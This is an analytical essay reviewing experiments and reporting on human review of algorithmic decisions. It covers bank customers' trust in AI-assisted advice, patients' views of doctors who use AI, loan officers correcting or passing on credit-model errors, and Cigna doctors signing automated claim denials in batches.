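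The bankers agreed with the AI on 70% of 270 recommendations and disagreed on about 81, so they weren't rubber-stamping. Every recommendation was a yes or a no, so in each disagreement either the banker or the AI was right. A net loss of 3 points means that the banker was right in roughly 36 of these cases and the AI in roughly 45. The overrides left the advice about as good as before, or slightly worse, even though a 30% override rate might impress a regulator.

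For the second stage, the researchers picked ten of the loans and used the bankers' most common final answer on each. The bankers and the AI both gave correct recommendations on seven. They disagreed about two borrowers, both of whom repaid. The bankers replaced a correct AI recommendation with a wrong one when they advised against lending to a care worker with an income of €25,000, and they corrected a wrong one when they backed an engineer with an income of €97,200.

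### What the customers did

Between 4 October and 26 November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two of the bank's branches. For each of the ten loans, a customer could either invest €100 that the researchers provided or keep it. At least one customer in ten would receive the proceeds of one decision, picked by lottery, so everyone had some reason to take all the choices seriously. The customers first decided alone, then received advice and decided again. The researchers excluded seven people who had given the same answers for every loan, which left 130.

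The researchers randomly varied what customers read about the adviser. Forty-five customers read that the advice came from an AI, 42 that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI, and 43 that it came from a bank manager. The last group received the same advice as the second but was not told about the AI.

The simplest comparison uses the four loans on which the AI and the bankers gave identical recommendations and risk ratings. Customers followed the advice in 79.2% of decisions when they thought it came from a banker working with an AI, and in 68.3% when they thought it came from an AI alone. A regression on all ten loans, which adjusts for factors such as the customer's age and first choice, estimates the difference at 15.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points. But this estimate still depends on the four loans with identical advice, because the regression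 gives every combination of loan and advice its own baseline.

Hiding the AI's role made no significant difference to how often customers followed the advice. Those who read only about a banker followed it about 5 points more often than those who knew the banker had used an AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Customers did follow the advice considerably less often when the bank left out the banker.

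Involving a banker made the most difference for loans that the advice rated as risky. Customers followed the advice on those loans 21 points more often when a banker was involved. For safer loans, the increase was 9 points and not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people rely on a human when they feel unsure. They may be right, but the difference between the two figures could also be due to chance, and each figure is based on only two loans with matching advice.

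The study has other limitations. The customers came from two neighbouring branches, with just over 40 in each group, and took part a year before ChatGPT appeared. They invested the researchers' money, not their own savings. Both banker groups read that the manager's commission left no incentive to mislead them, while the AI group read nothing about incentives, so some of the effect attributed to the banker may come from that assurance. Both groups that knew about the AI learned that it had identified 70% of defaulters in a test, but nobody saw a figure for the banker's accuracy.

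### Why the banker persuaded people

Customers might have followed the banker because they expected better advice or because a banker made them more comfortable taking it. Yang and colleagues describe these possibilities using the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s. In this theory, people who take the "central route" weigh the quality of what they hear, while those who take the "peripheral route" respond to cues such as who is speaking. People are more likely to rely on such cues when a decision is complex or uncomfortable.

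Bank customers did not follow advice from the banker with an AI more than advice from the banker alone. This is evidence against one version of the first explanation, that customers value having two advisers who can correct each other.

The researchers ran a follow-up experiment online in the summer of 2024 with 100 German-speaking participants, 87 of whom remained after checks for attention and careless answers. They used the same ten loans but gave everyone identical advice. They also made the descriptions more alike, dropped the promise about commission, and told everyone that the adviser was right in about 70% of cases. Half the participants read that the advice came from an AI, and half read that it came from a bank adviser who had used one.

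Participants with a bank adviser followed the advice in 71% of decisions, compared with 65% for those with only the AI. After adjustment, the difference was 7.1 points and statistically significant. This is less than half the size of the effect in the bank, as one would expect if the earlier descriptions had inflated that effect. However, the two estimates are imprecise enough that the true effects might not differ.

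Before learning who their adviser was, participants guessed how accurate each kind would be. They expected a banker using an AI to do best, with an average guess of 76%, compared with 69% for an AI alone and 65% for a banker alone. But these expectations did not predict who followed the advice, and taking them into account hardly changed the effect of having a banker.

The researchers then tested other explanations, including whether participants felt they were sharing responsibility with the adviser, and found support only for emotional trust. They measured this by asking whether people felt comfortable and content about relying on the adviser. Among participants who had been unsure of their own first decisions, emotional trust was higher with a banker. People who reported more of it also followed the advice more. It accounted for about 4 percentage points of extra agreement with the advice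 among the less certain participants, and none among the more certain ones.

The evidence for emotional trust is suggestive but weak. The experiment tested several explanations on only 87 people, so one may have passed a statistical test by chance. The researchers also asked about trust after participants had made their final choices, so people may have said they were comfortable with the advice because they had just taken it. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that customers followed the banker because they believed the advice was more accurate. In this setting, the banker seems to have largely signalled that the advice was legitimate.

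### When extra trust pays

Yang and colleagues report that involving a banker raised customers' final payoff by 45% compared with the AI alone. The payoff rose because customers gained by following the advice more often, as it was right on all four loans where both groups saw the same advice. They were advised to lend to two borrowers, who repaid, and not to lend to two others, who defaulted.

The 45% also comes from a logarithmic scale, on which losing the whole €100 counts for much more than missing a gain of €100. The advice was less valuable when measured in euros. By the study's payoff formula, a customer who followed the bankers' advice on all ten loans would have averaged about €111 per loan, and one who followed the AI's would have averaged €107. The customers' decisions before they received any advice averaged €115 across the three groups. The advisers steered them away from two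 bad loans, but also from a self-employed borrower paying 18% interest, who repaid and would have turned €100 into €231.

A banker's presence will help or harm customers depending on how good the advice is. Let Δ be the extra share of customers who follow the advice because a human is involved, and *a* the share of advice that is right. Let *g* be what a customer gains by following good advice instead of doing the opposite, and *l* what a customer loses by following bad advice. If customers can't tell good advice from bad, the human's presence changes the average result by

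Δ × [*a·g* − (1 − *a*)·*l*].

Suppose Δ is 11 percentage points, roughly the simple difference in the bank, and *g* and *l* are both €100. If the advice is right 70% of the time, customers gain an average of €4.40 per decision from the banker's involvement. If it is right 40% of the time, they lose €2.20. The banker is equally persuasive in both cases, and customers would presumably report feeling equally reassured in the bank's surveys. Yang and colleagues also warn that customers may rely too much on poor advice when a human is in the loop.

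### Patients give less credit to a doctor who works with AI

Adding a human did not help in two experiments on medical advice, reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024). The 2,280 participants read the same four short exchanges between a patient and a digital health platform, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Some believed that a doctor had written the answers, some that an AI-supported chatbot had, and some that a doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's answers. The last group was right, because the researchers had drafted the answers with ChatGPT and a doctor had edited and checked them.

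In the first study, 1,050 people of about sixty nationalities rated the advice as more reliable and more empathic when they thought it came from a doctor alone. They rated it no higher when they thought a doctor had revised a chatbot's advice than when they thought it came from the chatbot alone. The differences were small. If you picked at random one person who thought the advice came from a doctor alone and one who didn't, the first would give the higher reliability rating about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

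A second study, with 1,230 people who matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, produced the same pattern. The researchers also asked whether people would follow the advice, and they were less willing to when AI had played any part. But they found the answers equally easy to understand whatever the label. When offered a link to the fictitious platform, 19.3% of the doctor group, 18.5% of the chatbot group and 22.9% of the group with both saved it. These differences were not significant, so people may be curious about a service even if they would hesitate to take its advice.

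Participants preferred a doctor without AI, and adding a doctor to the chatbot brought no improvement. These data do not support the claim that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, although In-Mind cites this work as evidence for it.

Doctors may lose trust merely by mentioning AI. In an experiment reported in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a doctor whose description either left AI out or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. They rated the doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic whenever the description mentioned AI. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points without AI to 3.32 when the doctor used it only for administration, and to 3.15 when the doctor used it for treatment. A hospital that cares mainly about such ratings has a reason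 to advertise its doctors and not mention its AI, even if the AI makes the doctors better at their jobs.

### Who appears to decide

The bank's customers were more willing to follow advice when a banker took part, while Reis and colleagues' participants did not view advice more favourably when a doctor was involved. The wording may explain some of this difference. The savings bank told its customers that the manager, never the AI, decided on the final recommendation. Reis and colleagues described a chatbot as the author of the advice and the doctor as its editor. Customers and patients may care more about whether a human was in charge than about whether one took part.

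Research on public decisions loosely fits this idea. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reviews the few earlier experiments that compared full automation with a mixture of people and AI. In two of them, a human supervised the AI, checking either every decision or the ones about which the AI was least confident, and there was no significant difference in how fair people thought the process was. In a third, the AI advised a human, and for simple tasks people could see this as fairer than full automation.

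Yurrita and colleagues' own experiment used a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. Its 223 participants considered a combination of people and AI more able and more benevolent than AI alone. Those who saw the decision-makers as able and honest also tended to see the process as fair.

Another experiment tested Aoki's hypothesis that people's trust in AI in public services depends on whether someone assures them that humans are still involved, according to the University of Tokyo's *青木尚美准教授の研究論文が学術誌『Computers in Human Behavior』に掲載されました* (2020). Reis and colleagues mention an earlier finding that people trusted a combination of human and AI significantly more when they knew that the human would unequivocally remain the decision-maker. They suggest that the way doctors describe AI's role may be pivotal to whether patients accept it.

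| Experiment | What people read about the human's role | Compared with AI alone | Compared with a human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, investment advice | A banker uses an AI and makes the final recommendation | People followed the advice more often | No significant difference |
| Reis and colleagues, medical advice | A doctor revises and supplements a chatbot's answers | No difference in reliability or empathy | Less reliable, less empathic, and people were less willing to follow it |
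| Yurrita and colleagues, rental enforcement | People and AI identify illegal rentals together | More able and more benevolent | No comparison |

This explanation is only plausible, because the experiments differ in many other ways. The bank's customers could win money, while Reis and colleagues' participants imagined themselves in another patient's place. People may also think that a body is more individual than a loan, and worry that an AI will overlook what is unusual about their case. A direct test would keep the topic and the advice the same and change only who makes the final decision.

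If the explanation is right, institutions have a lot of room to choose a flattering description. A hospital whose doctors edit a chatbot's drafts could truthfully write "Our chatbot answers your question and a doctor checks it" or "Your doctor answers your question with the help of AI". Patients would probably prefer the second, although the doctor does the same work in both cases.

### What people want from a reviewer

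People who can ask for a review often want influence over the decision as well as reassurance. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed two reasons why people generally want a human, rather than another algorithm, to review an algorithm's decision about them. People want control over the process because it improves their chance of a good result, and a human seems easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued contact with the reviewer because it would let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer had understood them.

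This is close to the instrumental explanation of why people value a hearing, so the form of the review matters. An applicant has none of this influence if an officer silently confirms two hundred refusals, or if the approval step takes place before she knows a decision is coming.

People seem to prefer that a human approve an AI decision before they receive it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2023 conference poster, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues asked 295 people to imagine applying for a loan and to choose between a bank where a human checked the decision before it reached them and one where they could appeal to a human afterwards. Participants tended to prefer the check beforehand.

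That is a questionable choice for someone who wants the loan. A reviewer who checks every decision may turn an approval into a refusal, whereas people normally appeal only after a refusal and so have little to lose. The researchers told some of a further 974 participants that a human's revision could also go against them. This moved preferences towards appeals, though the effect was small and depended on whether a human or an algorithm had made the first decision. In Europe, an approval step can also deprive the applicant of her right under Article 22 to a review afterwards.

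Not everyone wants a human to decide. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a survey in which respondents learned whether a human or an algorithm would decide something about them, and could then keep that decision-maker or switch to the other. They chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article on the same research, reports that people are surprisingly open to algorithms that have a practical advantage, such as lower cost, greater speed or better accuracy.

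A majority of 52.2% is slim, and respondents could choose only a human or an algorithm, not a combination of the two. Still, the result suggests that the preference for a human depends partly on what people know about the alternatives. If a bank told applicants how often its software and its officers made mistakes, many of them might choose the software.

### Whether people can tell careful review from token review

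None of these experiments asked people to distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. The savings bank's customers all saw the same bankers' answers and did not know that those bankers had spent half a minute on each recommendation. Reis and colleagues' participants all read the same edited text.

A better test would vary both the quality of the review and what customers know about it. One group of bankers might have twenty minutes for each file and the authority to change the result, while another would have only a few seconds. Some customers would read only that a banker had reviewed the advice, while others would also learn how long the banker had taken and how often that banker's past changes had been right. If customers who knew only that a review had taken place trusted both groups of bankers equally, the usual statement about human review would not help them judge its quality.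 If customers who had the extra details trusted the careful bankers more, regulators would know which facts to make banks publish.

Yurrita and colleagues varied whether a human was involved in the decision, whether the AI followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities, and whether it used public or non-public data. These characteristics had come up as important in interviews with 21 people who rent out their homes. In the larger experiment, only the human's involvement had a clear effect on how people saw the decision-makers. The type of model and the data may have mattered in combination, but only an exploratory analysis found this. Because the researchers varied who decided and not how well anyone reviewed, the result is only a hint that people respond more readily to a human's presence than to details of how the system works.

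Jonaityte (2026), in *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*, describes an experiment that randomly varies whether financial advice appears to come from a bank or an independent provider, and whether all customers or only wealthier ones have access to human support. The design could help separate trust in an institution from the value of real access to a person, but the results in the February 2026 draft are simulated placeholders, so there are no findings yet.

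When people cannot judge the human review, they may judge the advice by whether it sounds right. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) found that participants considered health advice more credible when it came from a nurse than from an AI. But whether the advice was intuitive had a larger effect, particularly when the health risk was high. So a doctor who catches an AI's plausible mistake may have to replace it with advice that surprises the patient, who could then trust the correction less than the mistake.

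## Do loan officers correct the algorithm?

Lending is a good field for testing whether reviewers correct a system's mistakes, because borrowers eventually repay or default. Researchers can compare that outcome with the model's prediction and the reviewer's decision. Their results differ greatly. In one experiment, experienced loan specialists did considerably worse than the software would have done alone, while reviewers at a large American lender seem to have spotted risks that its pricing algorithm missed.

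### Reviewers who knew that the model discriminated

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers would stop a model from discriminating. Most of the researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as borrowers. In February 2023, each borrowed the equivalent of €4.30, which an imaginary project then tripled. They could return as much or as little as they liked, and on average they returned slightly more than they had borrowed. They also did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for performance at work.

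The researchers then trained two models to predict who would repay well and two to predict who would do well at the sums. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. In lending, the generic model was right 92% of the time and the fair one 85%, but both figures are probably too high because the researchers had no separate group of people to test the models on.

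That summer, 1,411 professionals in the two countries, half from banking and half from human resources, each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. About a third worked alone, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. Those with a model saw the grade it gave each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers warned those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each banker received whatever one of the borrowers they had chosen had sent back, which gave them a reason to choose well.

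The professionals followed the fair model as often as the generic one, but they did not follow either very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. Instead, they earned no more than colleagues who had no model.

Even this weak influence passed on the bias. Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair model favoured Germans but not women, and those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

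Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. That fits how rarely they followed the grades, but it doesn't explain why their choices became less favorable to women when the grades did. A reviewer can distrust a model in general and still be influenced by some of its bias.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether reviewers can detect discrimination, because the researchers had told them about it. It shows how people act once they know, in a setting where the discriminatory model was also the more accurate one and the payment scheme rewarded bankers for following it.

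Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that many would do the same at work. They saw themselves as representatives of their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained of getting no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a whole profession, but the lack of guidance is a real gap. The AI Act requires that reviewers be able to disregard the system's output, but that requirement doesn't specify when they should.

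The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and giving reviewers data on their performance and possible biases. Such data would at least let an officer see whether she had been turning down women more often than men with similar applications.

### A second look that raised the price

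In *Second Opinions*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Woo, Kim and Ryu present evidence that human reviewers can add something to an algorithm's decisions. They studied loans from 2007 to 2020 at LendingClub, an American platform that matched borrowers with investors. An algorithm set each borrower's interest rate, and the platform randomly picked some borrowers for verification by a person, even when they needed no further check.

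The random selection matters because lenders normally send doubtful cases to a reviewer. If those borrowers then default more often, nobody can tell whether the reviewer was perceptive or was just given the riskiest applications. Woo, Kim and Ryu grouped borrowers with identical observable credit profiles and compared those LendingClub had verified with those it hadn't.

The verified borrowers ended up with significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' changes also helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted. If the algorithm gave two borrowers the same rate and a reviewer raised the rate for one, that borrower was more likely to default than the other.

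Reviewers might have caused the defaults that seemed to prove them right, because a higher interest rate means higher monthly payments. To test this, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding, which moved interest rates for reasons unrelated to any particular borrower. They estimate that the reviewers' changes mainly identified people who were already riskier. This assumes that the shock affected defaults only through interest rates, which would not hold if, say, the turmoil also changed who applied.

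They also argue that the reviewers saw the same information as the algorithm but processed it differently. This is the more surprising part of their claim, and it is open to doubt because verification ordinarily means checking what someone has said against evidence. A reviewer who discovers that a borrower's payslip doesn't match the income on the form has learned a new fact. A lender deciding what its reviewers should do would want to know whether these reviewers found new information or processed the same information differently.

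In either case, the borrower pays the higher rate, and the investors who funded the loan receive the extra interest. On a three-year loan of $10,000, raising the rate from 12% to 13% costs the borrower about $173. Suppose that reviewers raise the rates of 100 borrowers and 12 of them default, compared with 8 of 100 seemingly identical borrowers. The reviewers have found real risk, but the 88 borrowers who repay in full have also paid more. All risk-based pricing charges some reliable borrowers more, but here a borrower pays more than someone with the same credit profile because a random draw sent her file to a human reviewer.

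Part of the increase may reflect the reviewer's caution rather than the borrower's risk. Woo and colleagues model the reviewer as minimising an asymmetric loss, meaning that a mistake in one direction is worse for her than an equal mistake in the other. Suppose she believes that the right rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 14%, and that each point charged too little will cause her three times as much trouble as a point charged too much. She minimises her expected trouble by choosing 13%, one point above the midpoint. The borrower then pays the extra $173 because the reviewer was unsure and didn't want the blame for a default.

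### Disagreeing in the right cases

*The Power of Disagreement*, by Hongchang Wang, Yingjie Zhang and Tian Lu, reports a field experiment in which human review benefited applicants. Evaluators assessed real loan applications with an algorithm's help. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Each evaluator made an independent decision, received the algorithm's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Green suggested this order to keep reviewers from simply agreeing with the algorithm.

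The researchers counted correct approvals and refusals. The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, which is unusual for decision tasks.

In an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected it. When evaluators disagreed with it too much, the results got worse. An accurate system leaves few errors to correct, so frequent disagreement will overturn some correct decisions.

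Contradictions between the algorithm's recommendation and its reasons, which the researchers call algorithm self-contradiction, helped evaluators choose the right cases. For example, the software might recommend refusing a woman a loan but list her low debts and ten years of punctual payments as its main factors. Her file would be a good one to look at again. But when evaluators and the algorithm merely had different ways of deciding, evaluators disagreed with it more often without improving the results.

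*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's overview of his research, reports that showing the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators who had rich information and made things worse for those who had limited information. A plausible explanation is that reasons are useful to someone who can check them. An evaluator who learns that "unstable employment" counted against an applicant can look at the employment record, if she has one. If she has just a few lines about the applicant, she can only judge whether the reason sounds convincing.

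A companion study by Lu and Zhang had a similar result. Compared with decisions by the machine alone, human involvement significantly reduced defaults only when evaluators had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. These evaluators connected the features that the machine had highlighted with others that it had overlooked.

According to ASU News, review in the field experiment reduced the number of good applicants who were refused, without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. An applicant would much prefer this kind of reviewer to the one at LendingClub, though both improved on an algorithm. The lender also loses a customer when it refuses a good applicant, so here the lender and the applicant wanted the same correction.

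### Why less detail can help

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked how much of an algorithm's output a loan officer should see. They recruited American loan specialists in October and November 2024, and the 149 who completed the experiment had an average of 12 years of experience. The specialists judged simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit. All the applications had led to loans, so the researchers knew who had paid on time. The specialists earned a fixed fee plus ten cents for each correct decision, whether to approve or to refuse.

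The researchers also trained a model on data from 300,000 Home Credit applicants to estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that an applicant would repay. After a practice round, each specialist judged fifty applications in five blocks of ten. They saw nothing from the model in one block and its full estimate in another. In the other three, they saw only whether the estimate was above or below a threshold, which was 30, 50 or 70 depending on the block.

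| What decided the loan | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Specialist without AI | 68% |
| Specialist with the full score | 70% |
| Specialist told "above 30" or "below 30" | 69% |
| Specialist told "above 50" or "below 50" | 74% |
| Specialist told "above 70" or "below 70" | 67% |
| The model alone | 82% |
| Approving everybody | 66% |

The specialists did worse with the full score than with the "above 50" message. A perfectly rational officer could not, because the score contains everything in the message and more. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute the result to how people combine information. The model had already used every fact in the file, so a specialist's own impression added nothing to the score. Many specialists still gave their impressions considerable weight, in effect counting the file twice.

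A vaguer message can offset this mistake, as an invented example shows. An officer reads a file and guesses that the applicant has a 30% chance of repaying. The model's score is 60. She averages the two, gets 45%, and refuses a loan that she should have approved. Now suppose she sees only "above 50", and knows that such scores average 80. The average of 30 and 80 is 55, so she approves the loan. She has treated a borderline score as a typical good one, which happens to cancel out her excessive trust in her own guess.

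The vaguer message can also make decisions worse. If the score is 95 and the loan officer's own guess is 10%, the full score brings her estimate to 52.5% and she approves, while the vaguer message brings it only to 45% and she refuses. A coarser signal therefore helps only if it corrects more decisions in borderline cases than it spoils in clear ones, and Dreyfuss and Hoong needed an experiment to find out which effect was larger.

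The cut-off also has to be in the right place. Let *p* be the chance of repayment, *b* the lender's gain from a repaid loan and *c* its loss from a default. Approving is worthwhile if *p·b* > (1 − *p*)·*c*, which means

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

In the experiment, both kinds of mistake counted equally, so the right cut-off was 50%. The other two cut-offs grouped applicants who needed different decisions. "Above 30", for instance, covered both an applicant who scored 35, whom the officer should refuse, and one who scored 95. At a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, the right cut-off would be 80%.

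Even with the best version of the signal, specialists made more of the model's decisions worse than better, by a margin of 8 in every 100, so the bank would have done best on this task to use the model alone. That version closed about a third of the gap between specialists with the full score and the model alone, but the coarser signal helped by making specialists follow the model more closely.

That makes the technique risky when the model is at fault. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals' reluctance to follow the grades limited the harm the discriminatory model could do. A display that led them to follow the grades more often would presumably have passed on more of the bias. An officer who sees only "above 50" also can't tell a 51 from a 95, and so has less idea which files deserve a closer look.

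The finding also may not hold everywhere. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention concurrent work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that a coarser signal did not help people recruited online to check facts. And most of the specialists didn't want the version that worked best. When offered a choice, 69 chose the full score, 45 chose a message showing only whether the score was above or below a cut-off they set, and 35 chose no AI.

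### What the reviewer knows

The main features of the four studies are these:

| Study | Reviewers | Did they know more than the model? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 banking and personnel professionals | No | They passed on the generic model's bias |
| Woo and colleagues | LendingClub's reviewers | Disputable | They raised rates and predicted defaults |
| *The Power of Disagreement* | Loan evaluators working with a real algorithm | Varied by design | They beat the algorithm, mostly by avoiding wrong refusals |
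| Dreyfuss and Hoong | 149 loan specialists | No | They did worse than the model with every version of its output |

A reviewer can improve on a good model in two ways, by using information the model lacks or by recognising when it has gone wrong. The usual example of such information is soft information, such as an officer's impression of how well a shop owner understands her own accounts. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a small-business lender where officers make decisions after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to the algorithm.

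It is unclear how much room this leaves for officers. The company's model already uses 20,000 variables, according to the conference slides *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), and each new variable may capture something officers used to judge by impression. The profit figures are also partly estimated because, as a discussant objected in slides with the same title, nobody observed what would have happened if the company had followed the AI. The researchers had to assume that a borrower would be equally likely to default under the AI's terms and the officer's, although a smaller loan at a lower rate is surely easier to repay.

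Officers may also have less private knowledge than they believe. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined commercial loans for which bank managers had substantially changed the scorecard's rating. Fairly simple algorithms learned to reproduce the managers' ratings with more than 95% accuracy, mainly from financial variables. The managers also considered qualitative matters, such as how well the borrower ran the business, but gave them less weight. The algorithms' accuracy suggests that most of the information behind the changes was already in the bank's database, but it doesn't show that the changes were right.

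In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come from the harder ones. The experiment tested officers working in place of the algorithm, and officers who check its work may do better. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that people are naturally better at complicated cases, which is behind the common suggestion that software should handle the easy loans and officers the hard ones.

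Soft information can also become less useful. In another experiment in Lu's *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 small-loan applications, and the researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model to help write them. When 15–30% had used one, more qualified borrowers got loans and defaults did not rise. When 60–75% had, the applications became so alike that they revealed little about the applicants, and the evaluators put in less effort and approved more loans that defaulted. With more than a billion people now using AI, the higher share is probably closer to what loan officers face today.

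### What the reviewer is rewarded for

Private knowledge helps the lender only if the officer has a reason to use it well. An officer who has to meet a monthly target can find soft information to justify an approval, and one who knows the applicant personally may find it more easily. Chen and colleagues found that officers contributed less to profits when such conflicts of interest were more serious. Their soft information was worth more when the company judged them on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved.

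The effect of discretion is hard to measure by comparing lenders, because those that give their officers more discretion tend to pay and manage them differently too. Costello, Down and Mehta give this as a reason for running a randomised experiment with 428 lenders. The savings bank's advisers and Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists earned bonuses for being right, so their incentives were unusually neutral, but neither group improved on its AI. Good incentives stop officers from misusing what they know, but don't give them knowledge they lack.

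Reviewers' incentives also determine who benefits from the review. If managers ask about every default but never about good customers who went elsewhere, reviewers will refuse applicants and raise rates. The bank records no loss when a solvent applicant pays a percentage point too much in interest. To get reviewers to protect borrowers, a bank would have to look for customers who were overcharged or wrongly refused and count those cases as mistakes.

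### Errors that one file cannot reveal

A model may make random errors, such as attaching someone else's unpaid debt to an applicant's record. An attentive officer can find that kind of mistake in the file, but systematic bias usually shows only across many files.

Suppose that a model approves 70% of men and 65% of equally reliable women. An officer who reviews 50 applications from each group will see about 35 approved men and 32 or 33 approved women. With so few files, chance alone would produce a gap of nine percentage points or more about a third of the time, so she would have no reason to notice this one. With 5,000 applications from each group, chance would almost never produce a gap of even five points, and an analyst would find the disparity quickly.

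*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an online lender by comparing borrowers who were paying the same interest rate. Women defaulted slightly less often than men, so the lender was charging them a little too much for the risk they posed. Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, so by this measure their price was too low. The auditors had to estimate race and gender statistically to make these comparisons. An officer reviewing one woman's loan could not detect the pattern, because her rate would look unremarkable on its own.

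Reviewers may also be biased. In another study of small loans that Lu's overview describes, human evaluators favoured women. Algorithms trained on the evaluators' past decisions were less biased than the evaluators, even though nobody had designed the algorithms to be fair. Adding a person to a biased system may therefore replace one bias with another, or combine them.

Because a model learns from the past, a sudden change in conditions can make it wrong about a great many people at once, and a loan officer might notice this kind of systematic error before an analyst does. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) hypothesizes that lenders keep human underwriters for car loans partly as a safeguard against such shocks. If a town's largest employer closes in March, a local officer can take that into account the same week, while the model will keep treating the employer's former workers as steadily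 employed until enough of them have missed their payments.

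## Doctors who sign off insurers' automated denials in the United States

An American health insurer cannot judge its refusals to pay for treatment by their outcomes, as a lender can judge its loan officers by which borrowers repay. The patient may pay for the treatment, go without it or recover anyway, and none of these shows whether the refusal was right. Patients depend instead on two human checks, a doctor who signs the denial and an appeal if they dispute it.

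### Where the doctor comes in

An insurer may decide before, during or after treatment whether to pay for it. Prior authorisation is approval that the patient's own doctor must obtain in advance. In a continued-stay review, the insurer decides whether to keep paying for a patient in a nursing or rehabilitation facility. A claim is a bill for care the patient has already received.

Software usually checks first that the patient is insured, that the plan covers this kind of service and that the billing codes are in order. It can approve simple cases on its own. Traditionally, a nurse then screens the rest, and a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides the doubtful cases.

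An insurer can reject a bill without a doctor's review if the patient's policy had lapsed. But many states require a doctor to review a case before the insurer denies it as not medically necessary. A federal rule sets a similar requirement for Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, but allows another suitably qualified professional to do the review instead.

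The law therefore requires a doctor to sign off on denials but lets nurses and software grant approvals. This should favour patients, because the doctor can overturn a wrong denial but does not review correct approvals. If the doctor never overrides the software, patients receive denial letters signed by a doctor but are otherwise no worse off than if the software had decided alone.

### PxDx: 1.2 seconds a case

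In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described how doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed some of these denials. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks claims against a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for each illness, and marks a claim for denial if the test or treatment is not listed for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that medical directors then signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

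Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a case, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than seventy doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, said that properly reviewing and denying a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for low-cost tests. PxDx made denials almost free. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list. It had been paying for all of these tests without review, and its staff estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials and save about $2.4 million a year. Cigna added the test, although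 its staff expected the change to create "a negative customer experience".

The cost of a proper review had thus protected patients with small bills, though nobody intended it to. If Cigna had needed a doctor to read every file, it would have gone on paying many of these claims.

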